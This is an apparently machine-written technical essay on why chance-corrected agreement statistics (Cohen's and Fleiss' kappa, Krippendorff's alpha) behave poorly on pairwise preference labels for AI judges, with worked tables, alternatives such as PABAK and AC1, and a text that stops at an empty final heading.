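# Why Chance-Corrected Agreement Statistics Fit Poorly with Pairwise Preference Labels

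## Pairwise preference labels and the three agreement statistics

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Language model developers collect many of these labels to train models towards answers people like and to rank finished models. Raters often disagree about the same pair, so papers that publish preference data tend to report how much the raters agree. Many use Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for the agreement expected by chance. All three come from fields where raters sort items into categories, such as medicine and the study of news coverage.

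### How raters produce the labels

Collecting a preference label typically starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain why leaves change colour. One model writes two responses, or two models write one each. The rater reads both and picks the better one. Some interfaces also offer a tie, or a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The software then stores the choice, often as "A" or "B" according to the chosen response's position. The responses in position A for different prompts have only that position in common.

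The raters may be paid crowdworkers, specialists in the subject, or visitors to a public website who vote. A rater may also be an AI judge, a language model that receives the prompt and both responses and is told to name the better one. A third kind of rater is a reward model, which developers train on earlier preference labels to score one response at a time. The response with the higher score counts as the model's choice. Each rater produces a column of As and Bs, and a researcher can compute the agreement between any two columns.

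One reason to measure agreement is to judge the labels. Low agreement may point to careless raters or vague instructions, but it may also mean that attentive raters disagreed because their tastes differ.

A preference predictor can match a person much more often than two people match each other, so agreement between people is not a strict ceiling on a predictor's accuracy, though researchers also treat it as one. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of raters prefer the same response. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a predictor that always picks the majority's choice matches a random rater 80% of the time.

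The remaining common use is to validate AI judges. A developer who wants to replace paid raters with an AI judge has to show that its verdicts resemble theirs, usually by comparing how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

### Raw agreement and the case for a correction

Raw agreement, p_o, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute and read, but a score of zero doesn't represent chance-level agreement. Two raters who flip coins instead of reading the responses will both pick A about a quarter of the time and both pick B another quarter, so they will agree on about half the pairs. A raw agreement of 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than chance, which isn't obvious from the number alone.

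The level of chance agreement, which the corrected statistics set to zero, also depends on the number of labels and how often raters use each one. Raters who guess evenly among three labels agree on a third of items, while raters who guess between two labels but choose one of them 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, give this as the weakness of raw agreement, since random guessing scores high when the distribution of labels is skewed. The problem arises in practice in *RedactionBench* (2026), where raters mark which parts of a document to redact. Most of the text needs no redaction, so a labeller who marks nothing agrees with the other raters on most of it.

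Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, go further and call any raw agreement below 100% unintelligible. That seems too strong for two labels, where readers can easily keep the chance level of one half in mind. The objection is stronger when readers compare studies with different numbers of labels.

The usual repair is to estimate chance agreement, p_e, and subtract it. Chance agreement is the agreement one would expect from raters whose labels have nothing to do with the items. The estimate comes from the marginals, the overall frequencies with which raters use each label. The two kappas then share one form:

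κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement achieved above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) quotes Cohen, who describes the statistic as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". The value is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than chance. Its minimum is −p_e/(1 − p_e), which is −1 when p_e is one half.

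### Three estimates of chance

Cohen's kappa covers two raters and keeps their marginals separate. If the first rater chooses A on a share a₁ of the items and the second on a share a₂, then

p_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

With more labels there is one such product for each label, and p_e is their sum.

Hayes and Krippendorff (the latter devised alpha) object to Cohen's use of separate marginals for each rater. Two raters who use the labels in different proportions get a lower p_e than two raters who share the average of those proportions, and so a higher kappa for the same raw agreement. They argue that this rewards raters for a systematic difference that is itself evidence of unreliability. The defence is that Cohen's baseline has a narrower purpose, which is to test whether two raters with these particular habits agree more than their habits alone would produce. Both baselines are coherent,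 but readers need to know which one a paper used.

Fleiss' kappa handles several raters and pools their marginals. For each item one counts the pairs of raters who agree and divides by the number of possible pairs. With m raters, of whom n_ic give item i the label c, the agreement on that item is

P_i = Σ n_ic(n_ic − 1) / (m(m − 1))

where the sum runs over the labels. If two of three raters choose A and the third chooses B, then one pair out of three agrees and P_i = 1/3. The average of P_i over all items is p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared pooled shares, p_e = Σ p_c², where p_c is the share of all labels, from all raters, that are c. The number of raters per item has to stay constant, but as González-Prieto and colleagues note, different people may rate different items. That suits crowdwork, where raters come and go.

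With two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to the older Scott's pi (1955), which also pools the marginals, so it can differ from Cohen's kappa on the same data. The shared name makes this easy to miss, and Nørregaard and Derczynski describe Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's.

Krippendorff's alpha is a ratio of disagreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters and two labels with no gaps in the data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

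α = 1 − (n − 1) · o_AB / (n_A · n_B)

where n is the number of labels from both raters together, n_A and n_B are the numbers of As and Bs among them, and o_AB is the number of items on which the raters differ. The marginals are pooled, as in Fleiss' kappa. The n − 1 is a small-sample correction: it comes from drawing two labels out of the pool without putting the first one back. When every item has the same number of raters, the correction shrinks the distance between Fleiss' kappa and 1 by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so it fades as the data grow.

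Unlike the kappas above, alpha tolerates missing labels. For an item with m_u raters, it divides the number of mismatched pairs by m_u − 1, so that each label counts once however many raters the item had. An item with only one label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. Krippendorff gives an example with four observers and twelve items in which 41 of the 48 possible labels are present and 40 of them can be paired.

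The other feature is a distance function, which sets how serious each kind of disagreement is. The nominal distance is 1 between any two different labels, while the interval distance is the squared difference between two numerical values. The choice can change alpha considerably. On Krippendorff's twelve items, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance and 0.849 with the interval distance. Only the nominal distance makes sense for plain A and B labels, but a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" allows others.

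### One table through all three

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Both choose A on 40 pairs and both choose B on another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each rater choosing A on 10 of them.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (40 + 40)/100 = 0.80. Each rater chooses A half the time, so the expected chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

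For Fleiss' kappa, P_i is 1 on the 80 pairs where the raters agree and 0 on the other 20, so p_o is again 0.80. Of the 200 pooled labels, 100 are A, so p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is again 0.60.

For alpha, n = 200, n_A = n_B = 100 and o_AB = 20, so α = 1 − (199 × 20)/(100 × 100) = 1 − 0.398 = 0.602. The extra 0.002 comes from the small-sample correction.

The three results nearly coincide because the raters use the labels equally often and because 100 pairs are enough to make the sample-size correction tiny. Published examples show what happens when either condition weakens. *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation* (Passonneau, 1997) includes a 100-item table in which one judge chooses A 61 times and the other 57 times. González-Prieto and colleagues use a literature review in which two researchers decided which of 15 studies to keep, with one keeping four and the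 other nine. Krippendorff's simplest example has two observers and ten items. The coefficients below are calculated from the published counts. For the 15 studies, they differ from the printed ones by 0.001 because of rounding in intermediate steps.

| Data | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced table above | 100 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
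| Passonneau | 100 | 0.760 | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| González-Prieto and colleagues | 15 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.344 |
| Krippendorff | 10 | 0.600 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

Passonneau treats kappa and alpha as equivalent. That claim assumes both use the same p_e, which is not quite true, but the difference on her table is under 0.003. The difference is no longer negligible in the 15-study example, where the two researchers wanted to keep very different numbers of studies. Because Cohen's kappa uses separate marginals for each researcher, this mismatch raises the coefficient, as Hayes and Krippendorff complain. In the ten-item example, the small-sample correction alone doubles the result, from 0.048 to 0.095.

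Preference datasets usually contain thousands of pairs, and raters who see the responses in random order tend to choose A and B about equally often. Under these conditions, the choice among the three statistics matters little for plain A and B labels, and a fault in one is likely to affect the other two.

### What the statistics were for

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, published kappa in 1960. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes it as a measure of chance-corrected agreement between two raters on a nominal scale, which is a set of unordered categories. Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician, extended the idea to many raters in 1971, and the standard example is still psychiatrists who each assign a patient to one of several diagnoses. Alpha came from content analysis, in which trained observers code newspaper editorials, broadcasts or speeches. In Hayes and Krippendorff's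 example, five observers read articles about a political race and rate whether each portrays the challenger as a sure loser, a likely winner or something in between.

The best-known guide to interpreting the numbers also comes from medicine. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analysed diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or definitely not. They gave the same diagnosis to 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients (43%) and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients (48%). To describe the resulting kappas, Landis and Koch gave each range of values a verbal label. The right-hand column below converts their ranges into the raw agreement that two raters need when p_e is one half.

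| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label | Raw agreement at p_e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor | Below 0.50 |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | 0.50–0.60 |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 0.605–0.70 |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 0.705–0.80 |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | 0.805–0.90 |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | 0.905–1.00 |

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the sclerosis data. They gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular use. The balanced table's kappa of 0.60 counts as "moderate", but if the raters had agreed on one more pair out of the hundred, it would have been 0.62, which counts as "substantial".

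Content analysts apply a stricter rule of thumb. González-Prieto and colleagues give 0.667 as the minimum alpha for drawing conclusions and 0.80 as the level that counts as evidence of reliability. When p_e is one half, these thresholds equal raw agreement of about 0.83 and 0.90. Two raters could reach "substantial" agreement on the first scale and still fall short of this stricter rule.

### Two assumptions

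In all of these applications, a label means the same thing on every item. In an example from the medical-statistics text *Measurement in Health and Disease*, 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren reported both on a questionnaire and in an interview whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. The two answers matched for 86 of them, and Cohen's kappa is 0.80. "Yes" means the same thing for every child, so the overall share of yeses describes the children. In the sclerosis study, the marginals also reflect differences between the raters. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients and his New Orleans colleague in 44, which suggests that one of them used a lower threshold for the diagnosis.

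The share of A labels in a preference file depends on where the software put the better responses and on any habit the rater has of favouring one side. If the order is random, the share will be near one half regardless of how good the raters are.

The other assumption is that the marginals describe how raters guess. Suppose two raters both recognise the better response on 60 of the 100 pairs and flip coins on the other 40. They agree by chance on about 20 of those 40, so they agree on 80 pairs in total and kappa is 0.60, the share of pairs on which they knew the answer. More generally, if raters know the answer on a share s of the items and guess on the rest in the proportions of their marginals, then p_o = s + (1 − s)p_e, and the formula gives κ = s.

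That reading of kappa is correct for raters who flip coins, but two raters who never guess could produce the same table. They may have read every response carefully, agreed on 80 pairs for good reasons, and differed on 20 because one likes short answers and the other likes thorough ones. Kappa is still 0.60, although none of the 80 agreements was due to luck.

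## How storage order determines chance agreement

Most preference files use position coding, with A for the response stored first and B for the one stored second. A person or a script chose that order. Swapping the two responses of a pair in the finished file turns every A for that pair into a B and every B into an A, even though the texts and people's opinions of them stay the same.

Raters who agreed on the pair still agree after the swap, and raters who disagreed still disagree, so p_o stays the same. The marginals change, because each rater now has one more of one label and one fewer of the other, and p_e depends on nothing but the marginals. Rearranging Cohen's chance term for two labels makes the dependence easier to see:

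p_e = ½ + 2(a₁ − ½)(a₂ − ½)

As before, a₁ and a₂ are the shares of pairs on which the two raters choose A. If either share is one half, p_e is one half. It is higher when both shares are above one half or both are below it, and lower when one is above and the other below.

### The same judgments in five files

The two raters in the earlier balanced table agreed on 80 of 100 pairs. The table below shows the effect of swapping the order of the responses in some of those pairs after labeling. Raw agreement is 0.80 in every row.

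| Pairs swapped in the file | A share, rater 1 | A share, rater 2 | Cohen's p_e | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| The 10 where only rater 2 chose A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| 20 of the 40 where both chose B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| All 40 where both chose B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.111 | −0.111 | −0.106 |
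| All 50 where rater 1 chose B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.000 | −0.111 | −0.106 |

Cohen's kappa can range from −0.11 to 0.62, or from "poor" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, depending on the order in which the items in each pair are stored.

Renaming the labels across the whole dataset does not change kappa. Swapping all 100 pairs turns each share of A into its complement, which leaves p_e unchanged. Kappa can change when the labels are renamed for only some items. Such a partial renaming preserves the meaning of preference labels, but it would make no sense for most data that kappa was meant for. For example, exchanging "yes" and "no" for half of the Derbyshire schoolchildren would falsify their answers about smoking.

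Published preference data show milder versions of the effect. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight annotators decided which of two images better matched its caption. Pairs of annotators averaged 95% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. With the same agreement, a balanced file would have given a kappa of 0.90. The published figures imply a chance agreement, p_e, of about two thirds, which would result if each annotator chose the same one of the two positions on about 79% of the comparisons. This estimate is approximate because both published figures are averages over pairs of annotators. The majority vote matched the reference answer every time, so the skew probably came from where the better matches were stored in the file, not from the annotators' habits.

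### Random order

Suppose a script flips a fair coin for each pair to decide which response to store first. If a rater's choice doesn't depend on where a response appears, the response they prefer is stored first about half the time, whatever their taste and however much better one model is. Position bias violates this condition. With no ties, both raters' shares of A labels tend to one half, and so does the chance agreement p_e.

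It gets there quickly because the formula above multiplies two small deviations. With 1,000 pairs, each rater's share of As typically misses one half by about 0.016, and p_e misses it by about 0.0005. Putting p_e = ½ into the kappa formula gives

κ = (p_o − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2p_o − 1

When chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 60% becomes a kappa of 0.20, 73% becomes 0.46, and 80% becomes 0.60. The conversion sets coin flipping at zero but adds no information about the raters. If judge X agrees with people more often than judge Y does, X also has the higher kappa. The gap between the judges is twice as large in kappa, but so is its margin of error.

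In 1940, twenty years before Cohen published kappa, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a coefficient, u, that does not depend on storage order. It measures agreement among judges who compare every pair in a set of objects. As Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* explains, the calculation starts from a matrix that counts how many judges prefer object i to object j. The matrix does not record stored positions. Documentation from the University of Tübingen gives the minimum of u as −1/(m − 1) for an even number of judges m. For two judges, the minimum is −1 and u equals 2p_o − 1.

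### Every right answer in first place

At the other extreme, one of the two columns is an answer key and the file stores the right answer first every time. The key then consists entirely of As, so a₁ = 1. A judge agrees with the key exactly when it chooses A, so a judge with accuracy a has p_o = a and also a₂ = a. Chance agreement is

p_e = 1 × a + 0 × (1 − a) = a

and κ = (a − a)/(1 − a) = 0 for every accuracy below 1. For a perfect judge the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The same result follows from the version of p_e in *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for classifiers, when every true label is positive.

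Researchers in other fields know this behaviour well. *Assessing the interactivity and prescriptiveness of faculty professional development workshops* (2016) warns that kappa is automatically zero when only one observer's codes vary, and undefined when neither observer's do. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, kappa was zero for a quality check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199.

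A kappa of zero like this can be correct. The medical-statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes an Observer C who says "No" to everything and still agrees with Observer A 80% of the time, because A often says "No" as well. Kappa is rightly zero, since C has shown no ability to tell a yes from a no. But "No" is a real answer there, and C could have given a different one, whereas an answer key full of "A" labels comes from a clerical choice about storage order. The judge being compared with that key had to read two responses and find the better one each time, and its accuracy of 80% or 95% is evidence that it can do so.

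### The RewardBench loader

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) encountered this extreme in *Reliability without Validity* when they tested AI judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. According to their appendix, the standard code that feeds pairs to generative judges puts every chosen response in position A. In that order, Cohen's kappa is 0.000 for every judge.

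In April 2026, before testing the newest models, they predicted that the problem would persist, with kappa on RewardBench no larger than 0.05. They then randomised the order separately for each of 2,981 items, as the benchmark's own script for generative judges does. Kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898 across 21 judges. They list the prediction as refuted, although kappa exceeded 0.05 because the loader had changed.

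The table shows four of the judges. The third column is calculated from exact match, the paper's name for raw agreement with the reference label.

| Judge | Exact match | 2 × exact match − 1 | Kappa, random order | Kappa, chosen response always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.940 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.883 | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.000 |
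| Qwen 3 8B | 0.829 | 0.658 | 0.616 | 0.000 |

The loader changes both the file order and the order in which the judge reads the responses, so a judge that favours one position could have a different accuracy under each arrangement. This doesn't affect the last column, where the result is zero at any accuracy below 100%.

Under random order, kappa is within about 0.04 of 2 × exact match − 1 for all 21 judges, and within 0.01 for eleven of them. A balanced key fixes chance agreement (p_e) at one half, so the small differences must have another source. My best guess is verdicts other than A or B, since the exact-match figure excludes ties.

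Norman and colleagues call the gap between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute its size to each benchmark's label distribution. When κ = 2p_o − 1, the gap is p_o − (2p_o − 1) = 1 − p_o, which is the rate of disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the RewardBench key on 5.6% of pairs, and its gap is 5.8 percentage points. Randomising the order balances RewardBench's labels, which the paper describes as imbalanced. The gap on RewardBench is small mainly because the judges are accurate.

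### Pooled marginals

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same weakness, because their pooled marginals also come from the labels in the file. With two labels and a pooled share p of As, Fleiss' chance term is

p_e = ½ + 2(p − ½)²

The squared term can't be negative, so any imbalance in the file's labels raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. Fleiss' kappa for two raters therefore never exceeds 2p_o − 1, and it reaches that value only when the pooled labels are balanced.

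A key full of As does even more damage here than it does to Cohen's kappa. If the judge has accuracy a, the pooled share of As is (1 + a)/2, and the formula simplifies to

κ = −(1 − a)/(1 + a)

A judge that is right on 95.6% of the pairs scores −0.02, one right on 82.9% scores −0.09, and one that flips coins scores −0.33. All three scores are below zero, the value that is supposed to indicate chance agreement. Alpha differs from these figures only by a small-sample correction, which is negligible for a file the size of RewardBench. Under random order, Norman and colleagues' alpha and Cohen's kappa match to three decimals for every judge on RewardBench.

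Alpha is also used to check whether a judge repeats its own verdicts. *GenArena* (2026), which evaluates image generators, computes it over repeated runs with three labels (first image, second image and tie), and takes an alpha near zero to mean agreement indistinguishable from chance. That interpretation requires the better images to be spread over both positions. If nearly all of them came first, two runs might both choose the first image in 95 of 100 pairs and disagree on the other five, with one run choosing the first image and the other the second. Alpha would then be about −0.02, even though the runs agreed on 95% of the pairs.

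### Fixing chance agreement at one half

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, encountered the problem in a setting where random storage wasn't part of the design. Their toolkit measures personality traits of language models, such as politeness or verbosity. An AI annotator picks which of two responses to a prompt shows more of a trait, or picks neither. The toolkit compares these choices with a second column, which holds either people's preferences or a "target model" label that always selects the response from the model under study. High agreement with the target-model column means the model shows the trait more than its competitor.

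The main model comparison compares each of ten models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. The file always stores the two models in the same order, so the target-model column contains a single label. Standard kappa is therefore 0 or 0/0 for all 400 combinations of model and trait, even though the underlying differences are large. When the annotator made a choice, it picked GPT-5.1-Chat's answer as more verbose than GPT-4o's less than 10% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's more than 85% of the time.

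Kappa is still unsuitable for this file, even though position A always refers to the same side of the comparison. The constant column records who wrote the response, and nobody could have filled it in differently.

Findeis and colleagues' remedy is to set p_e to 0.5 by hand. The justification is that their trait annotator receives the two responses in an order that the toolkit randomises, so it has no access to the stored order. Imagine such an annotator guessing. Each guess lands on the stored A with probability one half, so if the other column contains a share a of As, the expected agreement is

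p_e = a × ½ + (1 − a) × ½ = ½

The a cancels out, so a guesser who can't see the stored order will match the other column on half the pairs, even if that column is all As or comes from a person who clicks on the first response 90% of the time.

The annotator's actual labels may nonetheless be far from balanced in the file, and this is where the estimated p_e goes wrong. Cohen's baseline treats label frequencies as habits, but an annotator who can't see the stored order can't have a habit of choosing the response stored first. If its choices pile up there anyway, something about the responses themselves must differ between the two positions, and the annotator has picked up on it. Subtracting that agreement as chance removes part of what the toolkit is trying to measure. (Whether agreement deserves a discount when one model is plainly better is a separate question.)

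The human preference datasets Chatbot Arena and PRISM store their pairs in random order. Their estimated p_e stays within 0.013 of one half for every trait, and both methods rank the traits identically. In MultiPref, a third human preference dataset, 77% of the preference labels select the response stored second, and estimated p_e ranges from 0.32 to 0.72 depending on the trait.

Of the traits the paper names, conciseness changes the most. People in MultiPref chose the more concise response on about 28% of the pairs where the annotator found a difference, which gives 2 × 0.28 − 1 = −0.44 when p_e is fixed at 0.5. The toolkit multiplies this by 0.66, the share of pairs where the trait applies, and reports −0.29, a clear dislike of concise answers. With the estimated p_e, the reported value shrinks to −0.06, which implies that p_e was about 0.34. The preferred responses tended to be stored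 second and the concise ones first, so the standard formula gave a low estimate of chance agreement, and correcting for it removed most of the measured dislike. The average shift across all traits is smaller, at 0.044, and the rank correlation between the two methods is 0.93.

The remedy works only if at least one of the two raters is blind to the stored order. If both see the pairs in file order and each habitually chooses the first response 70% of the time, they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs even if they don't read the responses. A baseline of one half is then too low, and 2p_o − 1 would give a kappa of 0.16.

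## One-sided comparisons and the prevalence effect

When a file records which model wrote the chosen response, the labels are the two models' names and don't depend on the order in which the responses are stored. This model coding suits head-to-head comparisons, where the aim is a win rate. But it makes the marginals depend on how often each model wins. When one model wins most pairs, kappa is lower than it would be if wins were evenly split, even if the raters agree equally often.

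### The balanced table, coded by model

Take the balanced table again, in which two raters agreed on 80 of 100 pairs. Suppose model X wrote one response in each pair and model Y the other, a coin flip decided which came first, and X is much the better model. The same 200 choices, counted by model, could then look like this:

| | Rater 2: X | Rater 2: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: X | 75 | 10 | 85 |
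| Rater 1: Y | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is still (75 + 5)/100 = 0.80. Each rater chooses X on 85% of the pairs, so p_e = 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 and κ = (0.80 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.22. Fleiss' kappa is the same because the raters share their marginals, and alpha is 1 − (199 × 20)/(170 × 30) = 0.22. All three were 0.60 under position coding. The raters' choices are the same under both codings, but the coefficients fall from the top of "moderate" to the bottom of "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

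The new figure also depends on very few pairs. If the raters had agreed on Y four times instead of five, and on X 76 times instead of 75, kappa would be 0.17 at the same raw agreement.

### High agreement and low kappa

Statisticians call this fall the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. According to Xie (2013), researchers had criticised kappa since the late 1970s, and two companion papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti made its paradoxes well known in 1990. The better-known paradox is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example, in which two raters sort 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi is −0.03.

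The other paradox concerns raters with different marginals. Suppose that in all 20 disagreements in the model-coded table, rater 1 chose X and rater 2 chose Y. The raters' shares of X would be 95% and 75%, p_e would drop to 0.725, and Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.27. Hayes and Krippendorff object to this effect in Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa and alpha would stay at 0.22.

Gwet traces the low values to the chance term. He assumes that each rater has a fixed probability of being right, whichever label is correct, and that the raters' errors are independent. If those probabilities are c₁ and c₂, raw agreement is

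p_o = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

and doesn't depend on how common each label is. Kappa does depend on it. For preference labels, let w be the share of pairs on which X's response is really the better one. Gwet's result is then

κ = S·w(1 − w) / [S·w(1 − w) + (1 − p_o)/2], where S = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1)

At w = ½ this equals 2p_o − 1, and at w = 0 or 1 it is zero. Two raters who each find the better response about 89% of the time agree on 80% of pairs. If X is better on half the pairs, their kappa is 0.60, and if X is better on 95% of them, they produce the model-coded table above and a kappa of 0.22. Their skill is identical in both cases. (With preferences, "really better" can only mean something like the choice most people would make.)

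### PABAK and AC1

The simplest remedy replaces the estimated p_e with a constant. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. With two labels it sets chance agreement at one half, as Findeis and colleagues did, which gives

PABAK = 2p_o − 1

Gwet lists the PABAK formula under the name G-index, which Holley and Guilford published in 1964, and gives a general version in which chance agreement is 1/q for q labels. PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it is 0.60 for the example raters under either coding.

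Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. He starts from the premise that raters guess on only some of the items, and that an agreement is due to chance when at least one rater guessed. Two raters agree on half of such items if a guess is equally likely to land on either label. The remaining unknown is how often someone guesses. Gwet approximates it by the variance of the labels divided by the largest variance they could have, which is 4p(1 − p) when p is the pooled share of one label. Multiplying by one half gives

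p_e = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 also depends on the coding, but it moves in the opposite direction from kappa. In the model-coded table, p = 0.85, so p_e = 0.255 and AC1 = (0.80 − 0.255)/(1 − 0.255) = 0.73. Under balanced position coding, p = 0.50, so p_e = 0.50 and AC1 = 0.60. With two labels, the chance terms of AC1 and Fleiss' kappa always add up to 1 (here 0.255 + 0.745), so any imbalance that lowers Fleiss' kappa below 2p_o − 1 raises AC1 above it. Storage order has the same effect. In the earlier file where every agreed choice was an A, kappa was −0.11 and AC1 was 0.76.

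The table below applies all three coefficients to Gwet's model, with raters who are each right about 89% of the time.

| Pairs on which X is better | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AC1 is much steadier than kappa here, as Gwet intended, but his justification for the chance term doesn't carry over to preference labels. He reasons that if a trait is known to be very rare or very common, an even spread of labels is a sign of a lot of guessing. In a preference file, an even spread of As and Bs shows only that the storage script randomized the positions. Taken literally, the formula implies that at least one rater guessed on every pair when the file stores positions, but on 51% of the pairs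 when it stores model names, even though the raters and their choices are the same.

Gwet also derives a smaller bias for AC1 than for its competitors, but his model treats every rating that isn't a guess as correct, which rules out differences of taste.

### Should skew lower a reliability score?

Krippendorff and other defenders of chance correction accept low kappa at high agreement because they consider agreement evidence of reliability only if the raters respond to differences between items. Two thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly, but if the temperature stays at 20 degrees all week, their readings can't show whether either one works. Similarly, when nearly every item gets the same label, raters have few chances to show that they can notice a difference. A coefficient near zero then accurately reflects how little the data show.

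This argument has a formal basis in *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993), which extends earlier work by Fleiss and shows that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are also intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from differences between the items. In the example, if X counts as 1 and Y as 0, the variance of a label is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The covariance between the raters, which reflects what they both respond to, is 0.75 − 0.85² = 0.0275, so the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.22. Under position coding, the variance is 0.25, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50² = 0.15, and the ratio is 0.60.

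The remainder, disagreement between the raters, is 0.10 in both cases. Switching to model coding doesn't change this noise, but it removes over four fifths of the shared variation.

The defence is strongest when a rater follows a shortcut. An AI judge might pick model X's response on every pair, perhaps because X writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards length. It would agree with rater 2 on 85 of the 100 pairs, more often than rater 1 does. Its PABAK would be 0.70 and its AC1 0.83, compared with 0.60 and 0.73 for the two human raters. A developer who relied on either coefficient would rate this judge above a second human. Its kappa would be zero, which is appropriate because its choices give no information about which prompts Y handles better.

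Some current work on AI judges takes this position. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses, such as whether the chatbot had refused to help. They showed each judge the same responses in six languages and measured whether its answers stayed the same. For 300 responses to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, almost none of which were refusals, Command-A's answers matched 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. Gemini's answers matched 99.88% of the time, and its alpha was 0.86. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that when raw agreement is high but alpha is low, the agreement reflects how common one label is rather than how reliable the judge is.

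Those two alphas differ because of a handful of labels. A single stray "yes" among 1,800 answers would give Command-A's figures. If the judge had also said "yes" to all six versions of one other response, raw agreement would be unchanged and alpha would be 0.86. The low alpha therefore means that the data offer almost no evidence of reliability, consistent with Krippendorff's argument, but it is not evidence of unreliability. Refusals were common on a second set of requests, about violence and other overt harms, and there Command-A's alpha for the same question was 0.91, although its raw agreement was lower, at 96%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that skewed labels can deflate alpha and kappa, so they also report raw agreement.

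### What the model-coded kappa measures

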